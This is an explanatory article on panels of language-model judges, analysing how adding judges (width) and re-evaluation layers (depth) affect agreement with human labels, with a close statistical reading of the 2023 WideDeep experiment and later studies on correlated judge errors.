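# Depth and width in stacks of language-model judges

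## Judges, panels, layers and rounds

A language-model judge is a large language model that evaluates text, most often another model's output. It may score an answer, choose the better of two, or check a claim, and its result is called a verdict. Companies and researchers rely on these judges because human raters are slow and costly, and because open-ended questions have no answer key that a simple program could check replies against. Zheng, Chiang and colleagues tested the practice systematically against human raters in *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (2023) and called it "LLM-as-a-judge", the name most people now use.

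Single judges make mistakes, and an obvious remedy is to use several. A panel becomes wider when more judges evaluate the same item separately, and deeper when judges read the earlier evaluations and judge again. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2023) tried both in *Wider and Deeper LLM Networks are Fairer LLM Evaluators* and found that a second layer helped but a third did not. Width and depth both require more requests to a model, so they draw on the same budget.

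### From question to verdict

In the most common form of judging, the judge receives a prompt containing a user's question, two answers and an instruction, and returns a short explanation and a choice. In one example from Zheng and colleagues, the user asked for three examples of how the US central bank's bond purchases affect daily life. One chatbot repeated itself about the money supply, while the other explained the effects on interest rates, inflation and jobs. The judge, GPT-4, which was then OpenAI's strongest model, described the first answer as repetitive and chose the second.

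Judges can also grade one answer at a time, with or without a reference solution. *When AIs Judge AIs* (Yu, 2025) describes checklists that split one judgement into many small ones. Researchers check the verdicts by comparing them with human labels for the same items. Zheng and colleagues collected about 3,000 votes from 58 people, mostly graduate students, on answers to the 80 questions of their benchmark, MT-Bench.

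### One item through two layers

Suppose a user asks which number is larger, 3.8 or 3.11. Answer A gives 3.8, in one line. Answer B gives 3.11, wrongly but fluently and at greater length. (The numbers come from Lukassen, Weisser and Silbersdorff (2026), in *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?*, who use them to illustrate judging errors.)

The panel has four judges, so its width is four. All four may be the same model, differing only in their role prompts, which tell each judge what viewpoint to judge from. Zhang and colleagues give coherence, relevance, harmlessness and accuracy as example roles. In the first layer, each judge receives the question, the two answers and its own role, but not the other judges' work. It writes down its reasons and scores both answers from 1 to 10.

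In the second layer, the same four judges evaluate the answers again. Each judge's prompt repeats the question and answers and adds the first-layer evaluations, with reasons, from that judge and the other three. The judges still cannot see one another's evaluations from the same layer, and no prompt includes the human label. Depth is the number of successive layers, so here it is two. Four judges in two layers make eight calls, or requests to a model.

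The scores below are invented.

| Role prompt | First layer: A / B | Second layer: A / B |
|---|---|---|
| Coherence | 6 / 7 | 8 / 4 |
| Relevance | 6 / 7 | 8 / 5 |
| Harmlessness | 9 / 9 | 9 / 7 |
| Accuracy | 10 / 2 | 10 / 2 |

Aggregation is the rule that turns these numbers into one verdict, and in the first layer the verdict depends on the rule. Two judges put B ahead, one puts A ahead and one has them level, so a majority vote picks the wrong answer. The average scores are 7.75 for A and 6.25 for B, so averaging picks the right one, because a single judge gave an extreme score. By the second layer the other three have read the accuracy judge's reason (0.80 is more than 0.11), and both rules pick A. The accuracy judge could have switched to B instead, since its second prompt contained two evaluations in favour of B, and the panel would then have lost its one useful observation.

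In Zhang and colleagues' design, a model proposes new roles for each question, which adds a ninth call. From the second layer on, every judge receives the combined list of roles, so if the same model serves as every judge, the prompts differ only in which earlier evaluation counts as the judge's own.

The number of calls is a rough measure of cost, because later prompts are longer. With four judges, each of the four second-layer prompts contains four evaluations, or sixteen in all; with eight judges there would be sixty-four. Writers on debate among models usually speak of rounds rather than layers, and some count only the rounds of discussion. Zhang and colleagues, for example, describe their two-layer system as having one round of discussion, though it has two rounds if every pass counts.

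### What does not count as depth

A language model normally picks its words partly at random, so the same judge can give different verdicts on the same prompt. Running it again and pooling the verdicts adds width, because no run takes another's verdict as input. In *Rating Roulette*, Haldar and Hockenmaier (2025) ran three judges three times each to spot factual errors in summaries. They measured balanced accuracy, the mean of a judge's accuracy on sound summaries and its accuracy on faulty ones. For the model Qwen 3, a majority vote over three runs reached 80.6 percent, compared with 79.4 percent for an average single run. For a DeepSeek model, the figures were 72.3 and 69.8 percent.

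A judge can also reason for longer within one call. Zheng and colleagues had GPT-4 judge pairs of answers to ten maths questions, each pair in both orders. It accepted a wrong answer in 14 of 20 cases, but in 6 when prompted to solve the problem first. When they obtained its solution in a separate call and pasted it into the judging prompt, the failures fell to 3. This arrangement has two successive calls but only one layer, because the second call receives a solution, not an evaluation. Reasoning still competes strongly with more elaborate set-ups. *Judging the Judges* (2026) reports that step-by-step reasoning was the best single strategy for three models on LLMBar, a benchmark that includes deliberately misleading answers.

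The meta-judge is a harder case. It reads other judges' evaluations without having taken part in the earlier layer. In the experiments of *Judging with Many Minds* (2025), it either selects one judgement from a pool or draws its own conclusion from them all. Like a second layer, it comes later in the chain and can weigh reasons. But it is a single judge with no earlier verdict of its own in the prompt, and it needs one call where a second layer of four judges needs four. Zhang and colleagues compare their system to academic peer review, where the first layer corresponds to blind reviews, the later layers to discussion, and the aggregation rule to the chair who decides at the end. This chair differs from a meta-judge because the aggregation rule is plain arithmetic and needs no call.

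### The yardsticks

Accuracy is the share of items on which the verdict matches the human label. How good a given accuracy is depends on the number of labels, because random guessing is right about 50 percent of the time with two equally common labels and 33 percent with three, such as "first better", "second better" and "tie".

Macro-F1 averages the F1 scores of all labels with equal weight, so neglecting even a rare label lowers it considerably. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall. For ties, precision is the share of the judge's tie verdicts that people also labelled as ties, and recall is the share of human-labelled ties that the judge also called ties. Zhang and colleagues built a benchmark of 2,553 items, 482 of them ties. If a judge got every other item right but split the ties evenly between the other two labels, it would have an accuracy of 81 percent but a Macro-F1 of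 only about 0.60.

Cohen's kappa corrects for luck:

κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

Here pₒ is the observed agreement between two raters, and pₑ is the agreement expected by chance, given how often each rater uses each label. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, 0 means no better than chance, and a negative value means worse than chance. Haldar and Hockenmaier show why correcting for chance matters. If two raters each use the same label 95 percent of the time, they would agree on 90.5 percent of items by chance, so an observed agreement of 90 percent gives a kappa slightly below zero.

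Krippendorff's alpha similarly measures agreement among any number of raters. It allows for missing ratings, and on a numerical scale it can give small disagreements less weight than large ones. *An Empirical Study of LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) defines it as α = 1 − Dₒ/Dₑ, where Dₒ is the observed disagreement and Dₑ is the disagreement expected by chance. A value of 1 means no disagreement, and researchers commonly treat 0.8 as the threshold for good agreement.

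*LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (2026) warns that both chance-corrected measures can look low when one label dominates, even if the judges nearly always match, so it reports raw agreement beside them. Chance agreement explains only part of some gaps between accuracy and kappa. In *Reliability without Validity*, Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026) tested 21 judges on MT-Bench and found raw agreement with people 34 to 41 percentage points above kappa. Gemini 3.1 Pro had raw agreement of 0.849 and a kappa of 0.511. With three equally common labels, chance correction alone would lower 0.849 only to about 0.77. Norman and colleagues exclude human ties from raw agreement but appear to include them in kappa, which probably accounts for much of the remaining gap.

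### What agreement with people can show

People also disagree with one another. With ties excluded, human raters in Zheng and colleagues' study agreed with each other on 81 percent of votes, and GPT-4 agreed with them on 85 percent.

This limits accuracy as a measure of judges. Suppose each person independently departs from the common view on one in ten two-way choices. Two people then agree 82 percent of the time (0.9² + 0.1²), and a judge that always gave the common view would match any one person's label only 90 percent of the time. A panel at 88 percent could therefore gain only about two percentage points on such labels, whatever its depth.

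Pooling several people's ratings gives a steadier label, but it can also make a model look better than the human raters. *When Agreement Hides Disagreement* (He, Shan and colleagues, 2026) re-examined ratings of commit messages, the notes that programmers attach to code changes. Six people had rated how well each message explained the reason for a change. On the messages they disputed most, GPT-4 agreed with the median human rating at an alpha of 0.63, while the raters agreed with one another at only 0.40. This comparison favoured GPT-4 because a median is less noisy than an individual rating. When the paper compared each rater with the median of the other five, the human figure rose to 0.57, and the remaining difference was not statistically significant. Three frontier models and two multi-agent judging methods fell below this fairer human baseline in most comparisons, although both multi-agent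 methods matched it on code readability.

### Random error and shared error

Three systematic errors that judges make matter especially for panels. Position bias leads a judge to favour an answer because of its place in the prompt, often the first. Verbosity bias leads it to favour the longer answer even when that answer is no better. Bandwagon bias leads it to favour whatever a majority supposedly believes.

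These biases vary by model and have changed with time. In 2023, Zheng and colleagues found that GPT-4 gave the same verdict in both orders for only 65 percent of the closely matched pairs of answers they tested. Lukassen and colleagues found that none of five language models from 2026 crossed the study's threshold for position or bandwagon bias, but all five marked down a good answer when it contained padding. In *Judging the Judges*, three models favoured longer answers and Claude favoured shorter ones.

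Bandwagon bias is the bias most relevant to depth, because a second-layer prompt includes other judges' decisions. The 2026 models passed only a mild test of this bias, which added an unsupported claim such as that 90 percent of people believed one answer was better. Other judges' evaluations come with scores and arguments, so a judge that ignores the bare claim may still follow the other judges.

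Adding judges does little to reduce a bias they all share. A judge's score can be modeled as the sum of the answer's true quality, a bias common to the panel, and a random error that differs from judge to judge. Averaging k such scores divides the typical size of the random error by the square root of k but leaves the other two parts unchanged. With twelve judges, the random error falls to 0.29 of a single judge's (Arbuzov, 2026, *Decision System Engineering*).

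A majority vote can be more or less accurate than a single judge, depending on how likely each judge is to be right. If each of three judges has an independent 70 percent chance of being right on an item, the majority is right 78 percent of the time. If the item misleads them and each has only a 40 percent chance, the majority is right 35 percent of the time.

Repeating a prompt cannot reveal an error that the judge makes every time. Norman and colleagues found that Qwen 3 8B, a small model, reproduced its own verdicts almost perfectly, with a reliability of 0.992, even though its preference for one position was 19 percentage points away from an even split. To separate bias from random variation, Lukassen and colleagues sent each original prompt twice. They attributed verdict changes to bias only to the extent that a misleading cue caused more of them than repetition alone did.

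Changing the procedure can sometimes remove errors that averaging doesn't. If a judge favours the first answer, asking again with the answers swapped reverses the bias, and the two errors cancel. Arbuzov notes that swapping does not reduce verbosity bias, because changing the order doesn't change which answer is longer.

Using different models as judges helps less than one might hope, because their errors overlap. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) found that nine judges from seven model families were all wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, where independent errors would have produced fewer than one such item.

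Another layer might reduce either random error or shared error. If it reduces only random error, extra judges in the first layer could do the same with shorter prompts. Shared error is harder to correct. In the invented case above, three judges changed their scores because the fourth had not made their mistake. Had all four favoured B, the second-layer prompts would have held four arguments for the wrong answer and none against it. Even an improvement after discussion is weak evidence that discussion helped, since judges may also improve by simply trying again. Isolating the effect of discussion requires a solo reference, a run in which the same judges repeat the task without seeing one another's output. Experiments therefore need to measure which kind of error another layer corrects, and whether it does so better than using the same number of calls to widen the first layer.

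## The 2023 experiment that found two layers best

The claim that a second layer of judges helps but a third does not comes from one experiment, published in August 2023 by Zhang and colleagues at the Chinese Academy of Sciences and Alibaba. They modelled their system, WideDeep, on a neural network, in which layers of simple units called neurons pass numbers forward. Each "neuron" in WideDeep is an entire language model answering a prompt. The survey *LLMs-as-Judges* (2024) describes WideDeep as aggregating information "at the LLM's neuro-level", which can mislead because the system does not use any model's internal neurons.

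An ordinary neural network learns by adjusting the numerical weights on its connections, and its units specialise as it does so. WideDeep does not train its models. The wording of the prompts takes the place of the weights, so Zhang and colleagues had to write in by hand the two properties they wanted to imitate: first-layer judges that look for different things, and later layers that combine their findings.

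### A network made of prompts

The model that proposes the roles is given the question and both answers. Its prompt doesn't name the type of task, but the roles generally suit the task. Questions about harmful content produced roles such as Safety, Legal and Ethical, and programming questions produced Correctness and Efficiency. Unless the experimenters set a cap, each role gets its own judge, so the width of the panel varies from item to item.

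The first-layer prompt describes the judge as a member of an "expert group" and gives it one role as its "Angle of View". The judge writes its explanation before its two scores. That order matters because a model generates text in order, so a score written first cannot draw on the explanation that follows. Wang, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models are not Fair Evaluators*, found that asking for the explanation first raised ChatGPT's accuracy from 44.4 to 52.6 percent on their 80 items.

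After the first layer, each judge's prompt contains evaluations only from the layer immediately before it. A third-layer judge therefore receives the second layer's evaluations but not the first's.

Zhang and colleagues also write this step as a formula, which in slightly simplified notation is

p(eₗⁱ | q, A) = Σⱼ p(eₗⁱ | q, A, eₗ₋₁ʲ, rⱼ) · p(eₗ₋₁ʲ | q, A)

where eₗⁱ is the evaluation that judge i gives in layer l, q is the question, A the pair of answers, and rⱼ the role of judge j. The formula is best read as a sketch of what feeds into what. Taken literally, it describes a judge that reads one colleague's evaluation at a time, whereas the actual prompt contains them all together, and its terms can add up to more than one, which a probability cannot.

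Zhang and colleagues tried four aggregation rules on two-layer panels. The first averages every score from both layers. The other three turn each judge's scores into a vote and count the votes from the first layer, the second layer, or both. Under the last rule, a panel of four casts eight votes, and if a judge changes sides between layers, its two votes cancel out.

### The benchmark and the baseline

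Existing test sets for judges were small, some with only 80 questions, so Zhang and colleagues assembled a larger one, LLMEval². They sampled it from 15 datasets built for training reward models, which learn to predict which answer people will prefer. The tasks include summarising, storytelling, dialogue and programming. People preferred the first answer in 1,050 of the 2,553 items and the second in 1,021, and the rest are ties. A judge that always picked the first answer would be right 41 percent of the time.

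*A Survey on LLM-as-a-Judge* (2024) lists LLMEval² among the benchmarks for judges. Zeng, Yu and colleagues used some of LLMEval²'s items in their own benchmark, LLMBar, which they presented in *Evaluating Large Language Models at Evaluating Instruction Following* (2023). They found that many pairs had no objectively better answer, so their labels reflected only personal preference, and they discarded or rewrote those items. They also tested several judges on 200 LLMEval² items, excluding ties. Weak and strong models scored about the same on these items, whether the prompts were plain or elaborate, but their scores differed clearly on LLMBar's misleading items.

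Noisy labels shrink measured differences in accuracy. If each item has one of two labels and a random share e of the labels are wrong, a true gain of g appears as g(1 − 2e). If one label in five were wrong, a true gain of five points would appear as three. Some of the small differences in the WideDeep results may therefore be larger than they look, though they are no easier to tell from chance.

The baseline is FairEval, a procedure from Wang and colleagues. It has the same model evaluate each item six times, three with the answers in one order and three with them swapped, and averages the scores. The swap is needed because the order can strongly affect the verdict. When ChatGPT compared its own answers with those of a smaller model, Vicuna, it picked Vicuna on 2.5 percent of questions if Vicuna's answer came first and on 82.5 percent if it came second. With six evaluations, ChatGPT matched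 the majority of three human annotators on 58.7 percent of the 80 items, with a kappa of 0.31. The annotators matched that majority 71.7 percent of the time on average, a figure raised slightly because each annotator's own vote counted toward the majority.

WideDeep differs from this baseline in its generated roles, number of calls and second layer, and Zhang and colleagues do not describe swapping the answers. Their main result, a rise in kappa from 0.28 to 0.34 on LLMEval², reflects all these differences together.

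### What the second layer added on the full benchmarks

Because each layer votes separately, we can partly separate the effects of the method's components. The table below gives results when every judge is gpt-3.5-turbo, which was OpenAI's cheaper model at the time. PandaLM is an older benchmark of 999 items, with answers from small open models.

| Verdict taken from | PandaLM accuracy | PandaLM kappa | LLMEval² accuracy (correct items) | LLMEval² Macro-F1 | LLMEval² kappa |
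|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FairEval baseline | 71.5% | 0.489 | 57.4% (1,464) | 0.466 | 0.281 |
| Average of all scores | 74.5% | 0.537 | 59.5% (1,518) | 0.445 | 0.320 |
| First-layer vote | 74.7% | 0.552 | 59.0% (1,505) | 0.462 | 0.316 |
| Second-layer vote | 74.5% | 0.550 | 59.6% (1,522) | 0.503 | 0.335 |
| Vote over both layers | 75.7% | 0.573 | 60.4% (1,541) | 0.504 | 0.344 |

On LLMEval², the best version of WideDeep beat the baseline by 77 items. The first layer, in which no judge had read another's work, accounted for 41 of those, so more than half of the gain did not come from depth. Moving to the second layer's vote added 17 items, and counting both layers together added another 19.

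On PandaLM, the second-layer vote got two fewer items right than the first-layer vote. On FairEval's 80 items, it was ahead by half an item, which suggests that the figures are averages over at least two runs, perhaps one in each answer order. Zhang and colleagues conclude from these comparisons that deepening the network is effective. The accuracy figures support this only weakly, but macro-F1 on LLMEval² rose from 0.462 to 0.503, which is stronger evidence.

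A vote over both layers did better than the second layer alone, which is a little odd. If the second-layer judges had used everything useful in the first-layer evaluations, adding the first-layer votes back should not have helped. Perhaps some judges changed a sound first evaluation after receiving the others, and the first-layer votes restored it. Or the larger number of votes may have averaged out some random error.

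Averaging beat the baseline on accuracy but fell below it on Macro-F1, probably because two averages over many scores are almost never exactly equal, so the panel almost never calls a tie. If a panel never calls a tie and does equally well on the other two labels, its Macro-F1 is 4a / (3(2 − t)), where a is its accuracy and t is the share of ties. For averaging, this gives 0.438, close to the reported 0.445.

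Zhang and colleagues also tested WideDeep with GPT-4 as every judge, on a Chinese task that involved choosing among three responses. WideDeep's accuracy was 74 percent, compared with 68 percent for FairEval and 67 percent for GPT-4 alone. They get their "93% agreement level among humans" by dividing WideDeep's 74 percent by 80 percent, the rate at which people agreed with one another on these items. To estimate the saving in human work, they calculate the share r of verdicts that annotators must check to raise accuracy to 80 percent, using x + r(1 − x) = 0.8, where x is the judges' accuracy. If the annotators never err, they must check 23 percent of items for WideDeep and 37.5 percent for FairEval. Zhang and colleagues give no GPT-4 results for different depths.

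### Fifteen panels on 300 items

Zhang and colleagues tried more than two layers on the main benchmarks, but report only that performance dropped. The numbers come from a smaller set of 20 items from each of the 15 datasets, which they used to save money. They tested every combination of three depths and five widths. A width of "no limit" means one judge for every role that the model proposed.

| | 1 judge | 2 judges | 3 judges | 4 judges | No limit |
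|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 layer: accuracy (correct items) | 60.3% (181) | 63.3% (190) | 63.0% (189) | 62.7% (188) | 63.0% (189) |
| 1 layer: Macro-F1 | 0.471 | 0.470 | 0.479 | 0.489 | 0.512 |
| 2 layers: accuracy (correct items) | 63.3% (190) | 64.0% (192) | 64.3% (193) | 65.0% (195) | 65.7% (197) |
| 2 layers: Macro-F1 | 0.482 | 0.519 | 0.477 | 0.516 | 0.567 |
| 3 layers: accuracy (correct items) | 65.3% (196) | 64.0% (192) | 64.3% (193) | 63.0% (189) | 65.0% (195) |
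| 3 layers: Macro-F1 | 0.508 | 0.508 | 0.476 | 0.480 | 0.505 |

The original doesn't give the counts, but they follow from the accuracies, which all correspond to whole numbers of items. This suggests that each panel was run only once. Zhang and colleagues don't state the number of runs or which aggregation rule they used here.

Going from one layer to two changed the number of correct items by +9, +2, +4, +7 and +8 across the five widths. Going from two to three changed it by +6, 0, 0, −6 and −2. Summed over all widths, the panels were right 937 times with one layer, 967 times with two and 965 times with three, so the third layer seems to neither help nor hurt accuracy. Three-layer panels did at least as well as one-layer panels at every width, but they required more calls. Whether those calls would help more in a wider first layer is a separate question.

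The first column of the table covers a single judge, whose second-layer prompt can contain only its own earlier evaluation. A second layer helped most in this column (+9 items), as did a third (+6), and these gains cannot have come from discussion between judges. With three layers, the single judge got 196 items correct, one fewer than the best panel in the table.

The gain from a second layer also looks larger here than on the full benchmark. At unlimited width, it is 2.7 percentage points on the 300 items. On all 2,553, it is between 0.7 and 1.4 points, depending on whether one counts only the second layer's votes or those of both layers. The larger set is more reliable, because the best of fifteen panels on a small sample usually leads partly by luck.

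### How much of the pattern could be chance

The standard error for an accuracy of about 65 percent on 300 items is √(0.65 × 0.35 / 300), or about 2.7 points. That is roughly 8 items, about as large as the biggest change in the table.

Comparing this standard error directly with the changes is too crude, however, because all the panels judged the same items. If some of the 300 happen to be hard, they are hard for every panel, and that part of the uncertainty cancels. The usual tool for such paired results is McNemar's test. As Kotawala (2026), in *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation*, sets out, it uses only the items on which exactly one of two systems is right. If b items went from wrong to right with the extra layer and c went from right to wrong, the test statistic is approximately

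z = (b − c) / √(b + c)

and a value beyond 1.96 in either direction counts as significant at the 5 percent level.

Panels of four judges got six fewer items right with three layers than with two. If six items went from right to wrong and none went the other way, z is −2.4 and the loss is probably real. If 23 items went from right to wrong and 17 went the other way, the net loss is still six, but z is −0.9 and chance could easily explain it. The published table gives only the net change, b − c. Computing the total number of items that changed, b + c, requires each panel's verdict on each item, which Zhang and colleagues do not report in the paper. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) has since recommended that evaluators publish standard errors and paired differences alongside their scores.

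Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, gives a rough idea of the missing number by comparing very many pairs of models on common benchmarks. The standard error of a paired difference was usually about the same as the standard error of a single accuracy. By that rule, a change in the table would have to reach about 16 items to be significant, and the largest is +9. The rule may be too strict here, since two depths of one panel presumably agree more often than two unrelated models. Even so, the +9 change is significant only if no more than about 21 of the 300 items changed between right and wrong.

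Under Kotawala's sample-size formula, a test needs about (2.8σ/δ)² items to detect a true difference δ with 80 percent probability, where σ² is roughly the share of items on which exactly one of the two panels is right. If that share is 10 percent and the true gain is two points, the second layer's average gain in this table, the test needs about 2,000 items. LLMEval² is large enough, but the 300-item sample is far too small.

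The second layer brought a gain at all five widths. If it had no effect and the five comparisons were independent, this would happen by chance about one time in 32. But the comparisons share their items, and may share some first-layer evaluations, so they are weaker evidence than five independent tests. Together with the small gain on LLMEval², they make a modest benefit from the second layer likely.

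Adding a third layer had no such consistent effect. Panels of four and of unlimited width had the highest two-layer scores, 195 and 197, and their scores fell with a third layer. The single judge had the lowest, 190, and its score rose. Chance could explain this pattern. If a third layer had no effect and scores varied randomly around 193, unusually high or low scores would tend to be followed by scores closer to 193.

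### The fall in Macro-F1

Macro-F1 supports the view that a third layer does harm more strongly than the number of correct items does. At unlimited width, macro-F1 fell from 0.567 to 0.505 with the third layer, a large drop given that only two correct items were lost. It also fell by 0.036 with four judges and by 0.010 with two, barely changed with three, and rose by 0.026 with one. Except in the three-judge panels, the third layer did worse as the number of judges increased.

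Ties probably account for most of the drop at unlimited width. If they are as common among the 300 items as in the full benchmark, there are about 57. A two-layer panel that gave 24 tie verdicts, 11 of them right, and was right on 186 other items would then have a Macro-F1 of 0.57. A three-layer panel that gave only 6 tie verdicts, 2 of them right, and was right on 193 other items would score 0.50. These counts are invented, but they match the table's totals of correct verdicts (197 and 195) and nearly match the two Macro-F1 scores.

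If something like this happened, the third layer made the panel more decisive but removed most of its ability to recognise a tie. This could well happen if the judges came to agree with one another, because evenly split votes would become rarer. A swing of nine ties is also harder to attribute to luck than a net change of two items. But 0.567 is the highest Macro-F1 of all fifteen panels, so it may also owe something to luck.

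### "Similar to overfitting"

Zhang and colleagues say the explanation "could be" that deeper networks "tend to hold more homogeneous information, similar to overfitting in deep neural networks". A model overfits when it learns the quirks of its training examples and does worse on new ones. The comparison is doubtful for a system that learns nothing from examples, but the claim about homogeneity could be tested.

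The paper's explanation for the small and uncertain decline, that the judges were homogeneous, is a guess, because the paper reports no measure of homogeneity for any layer. The researchers must have had every judge's scores to apply the voting rules, so they could have counted how often all the judges in a layer agreed, or how often they were wrong on the same items. They could also have compared the wording of the evaluations.

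That guess is reasonable, given how WideDeep works. The judges are all copies of one model, and from the second layer on, their prompts are nearly identical. With four judges, each second-layer judge reads the same four evaluations, each written from a different angle, and writes a new one covering all four angles. The third layer reads only these new evaluations, so it sees points from the original specialised ones only if a second-layer judge repeated them.

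So the third layer gets much less new material to combine than the second. If homogeneity did hurt the three-layer panels, these prompts may have caused it, rather than depth itself. Zhang and colleagues did not test a version in which judges kept their separate roles throughout, or one in which the third layer could still read the first layer's output. Either might have produced different results.

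In another experiment, which bears on this indirectly, Zhang and colleagues removed the roles from two-layer panels. With two judges, accuracy fell from 64.0 to 62.7 percent, or by four items, and Macro-F1 fell from 0.519 to 0.499. At unlimited width, accuracy fell from 65.7 to 64.0 percent, or by five items, and Macro-F1 fell from 0.567 to 0.509. They take this as evidence that the roles are effective, but it is weak evidence because the changes in accuracy are again smaller than one standard error.

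At unlimited width, removing the roles lowered Macro-F1 by almost as much as adding a third layer did. Removing the roles should make the judges more alike, and according to the paper, so does adding a third layer. Together, the two results are the paper's best support for the homogeneity idea. But both drops are measured from the same two-layer panel, which had an exceptionally high score. If that score was partly luck, any change to the panel would have seemed to make it worse.

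### The comparison with peer review

Zhang and colleagues extend their comparison with peer review by noting that most scientific conferences also select papers using their best arrangement, many judges and one round of discussion. They rightly call this a coincidence. The analogy makes the system easy to picture, but it adds no evidence about the best number of layers, because conferences have deadlines and tired reviewers, either of which would keep discussion short even if a second round improved decisions.

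Human reviewers are also less homogeneous than WideDeep's judges. They bring different training and reading to a paper and keep those differences during the discussion, while WideDeep's judges are copies of one model and lose their separate roles when discussion begins. Human reviewers also take part unequally. *A Large Scale Randomized Controlled Trial on Herding in Peer-Review Discussions* (2020) reports that reviewers who joined the discussion had given lower initial scores than reviewers overall, which suggests that the critics were more active. In WideDeep, every judge contributes one evaluation per layer, however it rates the answers. Researchers ran the randomised trial to find out whether reviewers follow one another in discussion, so the value of the human version is an open question too.

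## How much each additional judge adds

In Zhang and colleagues' 300-item experiment, a second judge in a single layer raised accuracy by three percentage points, and further judges added nothing. The sample was small, but later studies of width similarly found that the first few judges help and the rest hardly help. Judges that never read one another's work still tend to be wrong on the same items, so a new judge often repeats errors that the panel already makes.

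### The jury theorem

The usual case for a wide panel rests on a theorem that Condorcet published in 1785. It concerns a group that chooses by majority vote between two options, one of which is correct. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) gives a modern version, which assumes that every voter has the same chance of being right, above one half. It also assumes that voters are right or wrong independently, so one voter's error doesn't change the chance that the others are wrong. Under these assumptions, a larger group (of odd size) is more likely to be right than a smaller one, and its chance of being right approaches certainty as the group grows.

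Take seven judges, each right 60 percent of the time. The majority is right when at least four of them are, so we add the chances of exactly four, five, six and seven correct verdicts:

0.290 + 0.261 + 0.131 + 0.028 = 0.710

The panel is right about 71 percent of the time. Three such judges would be right 65 percent of the time, five 68 percent and nine 73 percent, so even under ideal conditions each extra pair adds less than the pair before. Adding a fourth judge to three doesn't improve accuracy if a coin toss settles ties. The fourth judge can affect the result only by turning a 2–1 vote into a tie, and it does this to wrong majorities exactly as often as to right ones.

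Separate prompts stop judges from influencing one another, but they don't make the errors independent. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains, votes that have no effect on one another can still have common causes, such as the same evidence or the same way of thinking. All the judges on a panel read the same question and answers, and many of them learned from similar text. If one judge gets an item wrong, the item is more likely to be misleading, so the other judges are more likely to get it wrong too.

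Taking each kind of item separately still doesn't satisfy both of the theorem's premises. The judges' remaining errors may well be independent once we hold fixed everything they have in common on an item. But the theorem also requires each judge to be more likely right than wrong, and on some items a typical judge is not. Suppose each judge is right 80 percent of the time on three quarters of the items, and 20 percent of the time on a misleading quarter. One judge is then right on 65 percent of items overall. Nine judges reach 74 percent, while nine fully independent judges with the same average accuracy would reach 83. No panel can pass 75 percent, however large, because a very large one is wrong on practically every misleading item. Dietrich and Spiekermann (2012) proved a jury theorem without the independence premise, and summarised its conclusion as "large crowds are fallible but better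 than small groups".

### The effective number of judges

Error correlation measures this overlap. It is 0 when two judges err independently, 1 when they err on exactly the same items, and about 0.30 in the example with the misleading quarter. From the average correlation, one can calculate how many independent judges would provide as much information as the panel.

Let each judge's error have variance σ², and let r be the mean correlation between the errors of two judges. The average of k scores then has variance

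σ² (1 + (k − 1)r) / k

whereas the average of m independent scores has variance σ²/m. Setting the two equal and solving for m gives the effective number of judges:

m = k / (1 + (k − 1)r)

The formula comes from survey sampling and is named after the statistician Leslie Kish. Acharya, Pan and Verkhovsky (2026), in *ROPOLL*, derive it for panels of language-model judges. As k grows, m approaches 1/r but never exceeds it.

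| Mean error correlation | 3 judges | 5 judges | 9 judges | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 | 5 | 9 | none |
| 0.20 | 2.14 | 2.78 | 3.46 | 5 |
| 0.39 | 1.69 | 1.95 | 2.18 | 2.56 |
| 0.50 | 1.50 | 1.67 | 1.80 | 2 |
| 0.70 | 1.25 | 1.32 | 1.36 | 1.43 |

At a correlation of 0.39, going from five judges to nine takes nearly twice as many calls but adds the equivalent of less than a quarter of an independent judge. Halving the correlation would improve a panel of five more than adding any number of judges at the original correlation.

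The effective number describes the variance of an average, but it does not by itself determine how often a majority vote is right. *Majority Correctness in Social Networks* (2026) credits Kaniovski with the general point, made in 2010, that voters' accuracy and pairwise correlation do not determine the majority's accuracy. Suppose three judges are each wrong on 30 percent of items and every pair has an error correlation of 0.39, which gives an effective number of 1.7. If the third judge is wrong whenever any two are, the only other mistakes are made by one judge alone, and the other two outvote them. The majority is then right on 83 percent of items, compared with 78 percent for three independent judges. If instead exactly two judges are wrong together as often as the correlation allows, the majority is right on only 57 percent, compared with 70 percent for a single judge. A low effective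 number is therefore a sign of redundancy, but a panel's accuracy still has to be measured.

Running one judge repeatedly gives the most redundant kind of panel. FairEval, the procedure of Wang and colleagues, runs its judge three times in each answer order, and the formula suggests that a user would rarely want many more runs than that. If two runs of the same judge had an error correlation of 0.8, three runs would be worth 1.15 independent judges, and a thousand runs would be worth less than 1.25. Haldar and Hockenmaier gained one to three percentage points from three runs, which is about what one would expect from such a panel.

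*Replacing Judges with Juries* (Verga, Hofstätter and colleagues, 2024) compared a panel of several smaller models from separate families with a single large judge. Across six datasets, the panel did better, showed less bias toward its own models' answers, and cost less than a seventh as much. This result popularized both panels and the assumption that models from different companies make different mistakes.

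### Nine models, about two independent votes

Kohli tested that assumption on nine models from seven families, including GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-V3. Kohli drew 1,000 items from each of three natural language inference datasets and 1,000 from RewardBench, where the judge picks the better of two answers. In natural language inference, the judge reads two statements and decides whether the first implies the second, contradicts it or leaves it open. A variant called AlphaNLI asks which of two hypotheses better explains some observations. The three inference datasets are useful because 100 people had labelled every item, and Kohli took their most common label as the correct one.

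| Dataset | Effective number of nine judges | Majority vote | Best single judge | Predicted for independent votes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI | 2.18 | 72.0% | 71.8% | 94.0% |
| SNLI | 2.35 | 77.7% | 84.2% | 91.7% |
| AlphaNLI | 2.48 | 88.7% | 91.2% | 96.3% |
| RewardBench | 1.99 | 92.7% | 95.5% | 99.5% |

The nine judges were equivalent to between two and two and a half independent judges on every dataset, although the panel's accuracy ranged from 72 to 93 percent. On MNLI, the mean error correlation was 0.39, and panels of five were already equivalent to an average of 1.96 independent judges. The full panel matched its best member on MNLI and did worse than its best member on the other three datasets.

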